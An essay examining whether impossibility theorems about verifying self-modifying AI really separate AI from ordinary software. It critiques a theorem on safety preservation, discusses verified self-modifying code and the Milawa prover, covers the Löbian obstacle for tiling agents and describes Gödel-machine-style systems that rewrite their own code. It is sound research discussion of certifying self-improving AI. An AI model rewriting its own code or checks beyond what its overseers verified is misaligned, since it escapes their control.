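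"Every possible state of the world" is also more than anyone can demand of ordinary software. If someone had wired a bomb to explode when a particular calculator displays 4, using it to add 2 and 2 would kill people. We can invent a similar world for any output of any program, and for a program that outputs nothing. So the calculator is not harmless in every possible world, and no method of verification could prove that it is.

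People who trust calculators ignore such worlds because they are so unlikely. A defender can answer that developers would then have to justify which worlds they ignore, so they would still face a specification problem. This is correct, and justifying that choice is much harder for an AI agent than for a calculator. An agent may face people who deliberately arrange its surroundings to mislead it, and its own actions may create situations that nobody considered.

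This is a good reason to expect that guarantees about AI in open-ended settings will be narrower and less certain than guarantees about compilers. But it depends on how well people can model the world and write down what they want. It doesn't counter the parity argument by showing that Rice's theorem applies differently to AI. How well people can model and specify a task may differ between a code translator, a self-driving car and a household robot, and it can change as models and specifications improve.

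## Test whether self-modification is different

A proof about a program covers the version that engineers verified, so it may no longer apply if the program changes its own code. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey, describes language models that already train on data they generated and rewrite their own scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects them to tools.

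*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the most detailed impossibility argument about self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita also wrote the reply to Melo and colleagues that uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem. That reply relied on the premise that an AI might change into something nobody had checked.

### A theorem about the next version

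Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification with a transition operator, Φ, which takes a program and returns its next version. Applying Φ repeatedly produces a sequence of versions. Φ must always finish, but the versions it produces may run forever.

He then chooses a set of behaviours that count as safe. A program that never stops on any input counts as unsafe. His Theorem 7 applies when Φ meets three conditions:

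- If two programs compute the same function, so do their next versions.
- The next version of a program that never stops is also unsafe.
- At least one safe program, which we can call `q`, has an unsafe next version.

A program belongs to the set PRESERVE if the program and the next version Φ produces from it are both safe or both unsafe. Theorem 7 states that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it belongs to PRESERVE.

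The proof uses Rice's theorem. The first condition makes membership in PRESERVE depend only on what a program computes, so it is a semantic property. It is also non-trivial, because the program that never stops belongs to PRESERVE and `q` doesn't. Gumbau Mezquita describes the result as Rice's theorem "applied one level up", to preserving a property rather than having it.

### The same theorem for a software update

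Φ doesn't have to be something a program does to itself. It could be an update from a software company. Suppose that an update makes programs store their results in 32 bits, so that results of 2^32 or more wrap round to 0 and start again, like a car's odometer:

```
def update(g):
    def new(x):
        return g(x) % 2**32    # keep only the last 32 bits
    return new
```

Let's call a program safe if it always stops with a whole number above 0, perhaps because another program will divide by the result. The update meets all three conditions. Its effect depends only on what `g` computes, a program that never stops still never stops after the update, and one that always returns 2^32 always returns 0 instead. So no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether this update leaves its safety unchanged.

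However, if a program's results are always between 1 and 100, the update doesn't affect them. An engineer who has proved those limits knows the program will stay safe. Theorem 7 is no more an obstacle to that proof than Rice's theorem is to proofs about a single version.

The theorem does not apply to some operators. A correct compiler never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so it fails the third condition. The filter that Melo and colleagues propose changes what some programs do, but it also fails this condition because it replaces only unacceptable outputs. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, but says that this restriction reduces the capacity for self-improvement.

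The first condition also excludes many real cases of self-modification. Two programs with different code can compute the same function, and a rule that edits particular lines may make them behave differently. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) doesn't need this condition. It covers systems that change step by step, including a family that simulates other programs. Each step finishes even if the simulated program runs forever, but a correct verdict on the system's whole future would show whether that program stops. The result therefore rules out a procedure that always gives a correct verdict for every system in the class.

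*The Ineliminable Anchor* states the limits of its theorem. A checker can simulate any fixed number of steps, and the theorem doesn't cover procedures that may decline to answer or that handle only a restricted class of systems. *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) acknowledges that its main argument applies equally to other software, calling it "model-agnostic" and heading one of the closing remarks "Beyond AI". Its author, who is not an AI safety specialist, leaves it to others to determine whether the safety properties that institutions care about fall within the theorem's scope.

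### Predicting the next version of a safe program

In Corollary 4, Gumbau Mezquita draws two conclusions from Theorem 7. First, no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and determine whether its next version will be safe. Second, an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that eventually stops changing what it computes. He infers that only narrow AI can have a lasting certificate.

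His own example contradicts the claim about the next version. In it, a program is safe if it stops on every input, and Φ keeps only the program's answer for input 0:

```
def keep_zero(g):
    def new(x):
        if x == 0:
            return g(0)
        while True: pass       # run for ever on other inputs
    return new
```

This operator meets all three conditions, but it makes every safe program unsafe. So if we already know a program is safe, we can predict whether its next version is safe with an algorithm that always answers "unsafe". The undecidable part is whether the program was safe to begin with, because PRESERVE here contains exactly the programs that fail to stop on some input.

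The corollary's proof assumes that an algorithm for safe programs would also decide PRESERVE. But deciding PRESERVE requires an algorithm that works for every program, including those not known to be safe or unsafe now.

The claim is true of some other operators, including the 32-bit update. Take any program `a` and input `i`, and write:

```
def g(x):
    if stops_within(a, i, x):  # run a on i for at most x steps
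        return 2**32
    return 1
```

We know `g` is safe because it always stops and never returns 0. After the update, it will return 0 for some `x` if and only if `a` stops on `i`. So no algorithm can determine, for every safe program, whether this update will keep it safe. The claim therefore holds for some operators, but the example is an ordinary software update, so it doesn't distinguish AI from other software.

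### Versions that change for ever and stay safe

The claim that lasting certification requires a system to stop changing is false. As before, let a program be safe if it always stops and never returns 0. Now consider this operator:

```
def upgrade(g):
    def new(x):
        if g(0) == 5:
            return 0
        return g(x) + 2
    return new
```

It meets the conditions of Theorem 7. What `new` computes depends only on what `g` computes. If `g` never stops, neither does `new`, because it has to run `g(0)` first. A program that always returns 5 is safe, but its next version always returns 0.

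Suppose the first version always returns 2. The following versions return 4, 6, 8 and so on, so no two versions compute the same function. Yet we can prove they are all safe. The first version returns a positive even number, and adding 2 to a positive even number gives another one. By induction, no version returns 5, which would trigger the failure, and no version returns 0.

If the first version returns 1 instead, the next two return 3 and 5, and the one after that returns 0. Testing the first two updates would reveal no problem. The proof distinguishes the two sequences because it uses an invariant, evenness, that every update preserves.

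We can make the versions much more capable without losing the proof, which answers an objection Gumbau Mezquita could make, that a system that only counts in twos isn't general. Suppose each version returns its step budget on input 0. It treats any other input as a coded program, runs it for at most that many steps, and returns the program's result plus 1 if the program has finished, or 1 if it hasn't. The upgrade adds 2 to the budget, unless the budget is 5, in which case the next version always returns 0.

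Theorem 7's conditions still hold. If the budget starts at 2, every version is safe for the same reason as before. Any program that stops will finish under some version, so the sequence as a whole has no fixed limit on which of these programs it can complete.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that certificates for individual versions never combine into a certificate for the whole future. Induction can combine them if designers prove that the first version satisfies an invariant and that each change preserves it. If they can't find such an invariant, they may have to verify each new version separately, and he correctly points out that a system that starts running a new version before verification finishes will be uncertified for a while. Waiting avoids this but interrupts the service. Companies that install ordinary software updates automatically face the same choice.

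He considers having one AI verify another, and concludes that the supervisor would need a supervisor too. This assumes that an adequate supervisor must be a general AI that modifies itself. But a proof checker can approve a change by checking a proof that the AI supplies, without being a general AI or modifying its own code.

### Ordinary programs that rewrite themselves

Engineers have verified ordinary software that changes its own code. *Certified self-modifying code* (Shao, Cai and Vaynberg, 2007) presents a method for such proofs and implements it in Coq. One of the most common uses of self-modifying code is the just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while it runs. Languages such as Java rely on these compilers for speed.

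In *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, Myreen describes what he believed in 2010 to be the first proof of a just-in-time compiler against a realistic model of self-modifying machine code. He verified one version that translates the whole program before running it and another that translates each part only when needed. In the second version, the generated code can therefore call the code generator, which may then alter the code that called it.

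The processor reads instructions from a cache, which may still contain the old instructions after a program has overwritten them in main memory. A proof that ignored the cache could be correct about the new code while the processor ran the old code. Myreen therefore models the cache and memory separately, and treats code as data that the processor can safely execute because the two copies match.

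His proof uses an invariant that relates the original program to the changing machine code. At every step, the program's numbers must match those in the computer's memory, and the processor must be at the place in the machine code that corresponds to the program's current instruction. For the version that translates on demand, the invariant also requires an accurate record of which instructions the compiler has translated and where it put them. The machine code can change as often as necessary, provided each change preserves the invariant.

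The theorem covers every program that reaches its stop instruction, if there is enough memory. The input language has only eight instructions, far fewer than Java, but a seven-line program can calculate the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

### A proof checker that replaces itself

A just-in-time compiler changes its machine code to do the same job faster. Milawa, a theorem prover, goes further by replacing the part of itself that determines what counts as a proof. Davis and Myreen (2015) explain in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* how it does this without accepting a false theorem.

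Milawa starts with a simple checker that accepts only proofs written out in full, using a few basic rules. Such proofs can be enormous. A user can therefore write a more powerful checker, which accepts several basic steps as a single step, and ask Milawa to switch to it. Milawa agrees only after the current checker has accepted a proof of this claim:

```
For every proof x that the new checker accepts:
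    there is a full proof p that the original checker accepts,
    and p proves the same formula as x.
```

The new checker can thus accept shorter proofs, but it can't prove anything that was unprovable under the original rules.

No algorithm can test every possible checker against this requirement, so the user has to supply the proof. Milawa does not switch to a new checker without it.

The developers took Milawa through a sequence of 11 checkers. The second adds 26 simple logical rules, and the last can carry out chains of automated reasoning as one step. Justifying the switch to the second checker took 4,188 theorems and 1.7 gigabytes of proof files. Later checkers made the work much easier. The developers couldn't construct one proof for the first checker even with more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The second checker took almost nine hours to check its version of that proof, and the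 eleventh took less than three minutes.

Davis and Myreen also used HOL4, the proof assistant behind CakeML, to verify Milawa from outside. They proved that its logic is sound, that its 1,700-line core follows that logic, and that the program running the core executes it correctly. The trusted computing base includes HOL4, the processor model and a small amount of unverified startup code. The final theorem is that Milawa will never prove a falsehood, however its users apply the switch command, so it covers even checkers that nobody has written yet.

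Milawa therefore shows that software can have lasting guarantees even while it keeps changing. But people wrote its checkers and the difficult proofs about them. An AI could write new checkers too, but it would have to supply the same proof. A guarantee that an AI will never prove a falsehood would still be much narrower than a guarantee that it will never harm anyone.

### The Löbian obstacle

The HOL4 proof shows that Milawa's logic proves nothing false. Unless that is true, we can't conclude that a new checker is sound just because Milawa accepts a proof that it is. Milawa can't show this itself, because Löb's theorem generally prevents a system from establishing that its own logic proves nothing false.

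*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem for any logical system at least as powerful as the standard axioms of arithmetic. If the system proves "if X has a proof, then X is true", it also proves X. For example, a system that proves "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" also proves that 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove even this one case of the claim that its proofs are reliable.

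In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to AI agents that build their own successors. The entry *Tiling agents* describes an agent as tiling itself if it creates similar or slightly better agents, which do the same in turn. The difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle, arises as follows:

1. Agent A takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe.
2. A considers building agent B, which will follow the same rule and use the same axioms.
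3. A can prove that B will take an action only if B has proved that the action is safe.
4. To approve B in advance, A needs to conclude that any action B proves safe really is safe.
5. But B uses A's axioms, so A would be proving that its own axioms lead to no false conclusions about safety. Löb's theorem prevents A from proving this in general.

A could give B weaker axioms that A can prove sound. But B would have to give its successor still weaker axioms, and eventually the agents might be unable to prove much.

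Partial solutions exist. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. The paper also proposes letting the new agent think but not act, so that the original agent remains responsible for every action. This could mean preventing a self-modifying AI from rewriting certain parts of its code. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, similarly favours keeping a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm while the rest of the AI becomes very powerful.

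*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that common assumptions about knowledge and belief lead to inconsistency because of Löb's theorem, and offers two logics that avoid the problem. This is progress on how an agent can reason about itself, but it doesn't prove anything about an actual AI system.

The Löbian obstacle is a better candidate than Theorem 7 for a difference between AI and ordinary software. Some people expect advanced AI to approve its own successors forever without outside help, but nobody expects this of a compiler. However, the obstacle depends on the system's task rather than on whether it is an AI, and Milawa would face it too if it had to justify its own logic. The obstacle also limits only what a system can prove from its own axioms. Engineers can use stronger axioms to prove the system sound from outside, as Davis and Myreen did, but they have to trust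 those axioms.

People may find it hard to supply outside proofs for an AI that changes in ways they can't follow. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses a harder version of the problem, in which a system must build a successor that is more intelligent than itself but still trustworthy and helpful. One difficulty is that the system may not fully understand its own goals, so it may not know what to prove about the successor. Solving the Löbian obstacle wouldn't remove this specification problem.

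*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions whether agents should rely on proofs in this way. An agent's proofs about its environment depend on the probabilities it assumed beforehand, so they are no more reliable than statistical estimates based on the same assumptions. This is a fair objection to an agent that claims to have proved that its successor will benefit the world. It doesn't apply to Milawa's requirement for a new checker, which is a purely mathematical claim about which formulas have proofs.

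### Gödel machines, with and without proof

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, the best-known design for an AI that uses proof to improve itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the machine searches for a proof that rewriting its code would increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it expects to achieve its goal. It makes the change only if it finds one.

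This approach doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because the machine can leave its code alone whenever it finds no proof. Useful proofs are hard to find because the machine would have to predict how a rewrite would affect its future success, which requires assumptions about the world. If the new version will also change itself on the basis of its own proofs, the machine may also run into the Löbian obstacle.

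Recent systems have replaced the proof with tests. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents, selects some as parents and has them modify their own code. It then tests the new agents and adds promising ones to the archive. The agents can't modify the process that maintains the archive and chooses parents, although the paper suggests allowing this in future work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that Gödel Agent and Hyperagents also allow changes to the procedure that modifies the code. Such changes could help these systems find better methods, but they leave less fixed code on which to base an invariant.

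Testing makes such systems practical, but gives a much weaker guarantee than proof. Gumbau Mezquita illustrates this with a sequence of versions, each correct up to a certain input and wrong on every larger one. Each new version extends the correct range by one input. If the developers add only that input to their tests each time, every version passes all its tests but is still wrong on infinitely many inputs.

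A good score may also be a poor guide to an agent's later versions. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between agents' scores on coding benchmarks and their potential for further self-improvement. Their system therefore uses a measure based on all of an agent's descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). That may lead to more capable agents, but it doesn't show that any of them are safe.

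*SGM* (2025) describes a Statistical Gödel Machine, which offers something between testing and proof. It accepts a change only when the statistical evidence of improvement is strong enough, which limits the risk of accepting a change that brings none. This guarantee holds only if the statistical assumptions remain valid as the system changes. It doesn't limit catastrophic losses or correct a badly chosen objective.

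Keeping the total risk low over an unlimited number of changes also becomes harder with time. Suppose the developers allow a 1% risk over the system's whole life. They might allocate 0.5% to the first proposed change, 0.25% to the next, and so on, so each proposal has to meet a stricter standard than the one before. If each test can provide only limited new evidence, the chance of accepting even a real improvement shrinks towards zero. The developers can avoid this by collecting more evidence for later changes, but resetting the 1% allowance would break the original guarantee. *SGM* notes that the same limit applies to repeated online testing in general, which would include a company testing successive versions of its website.
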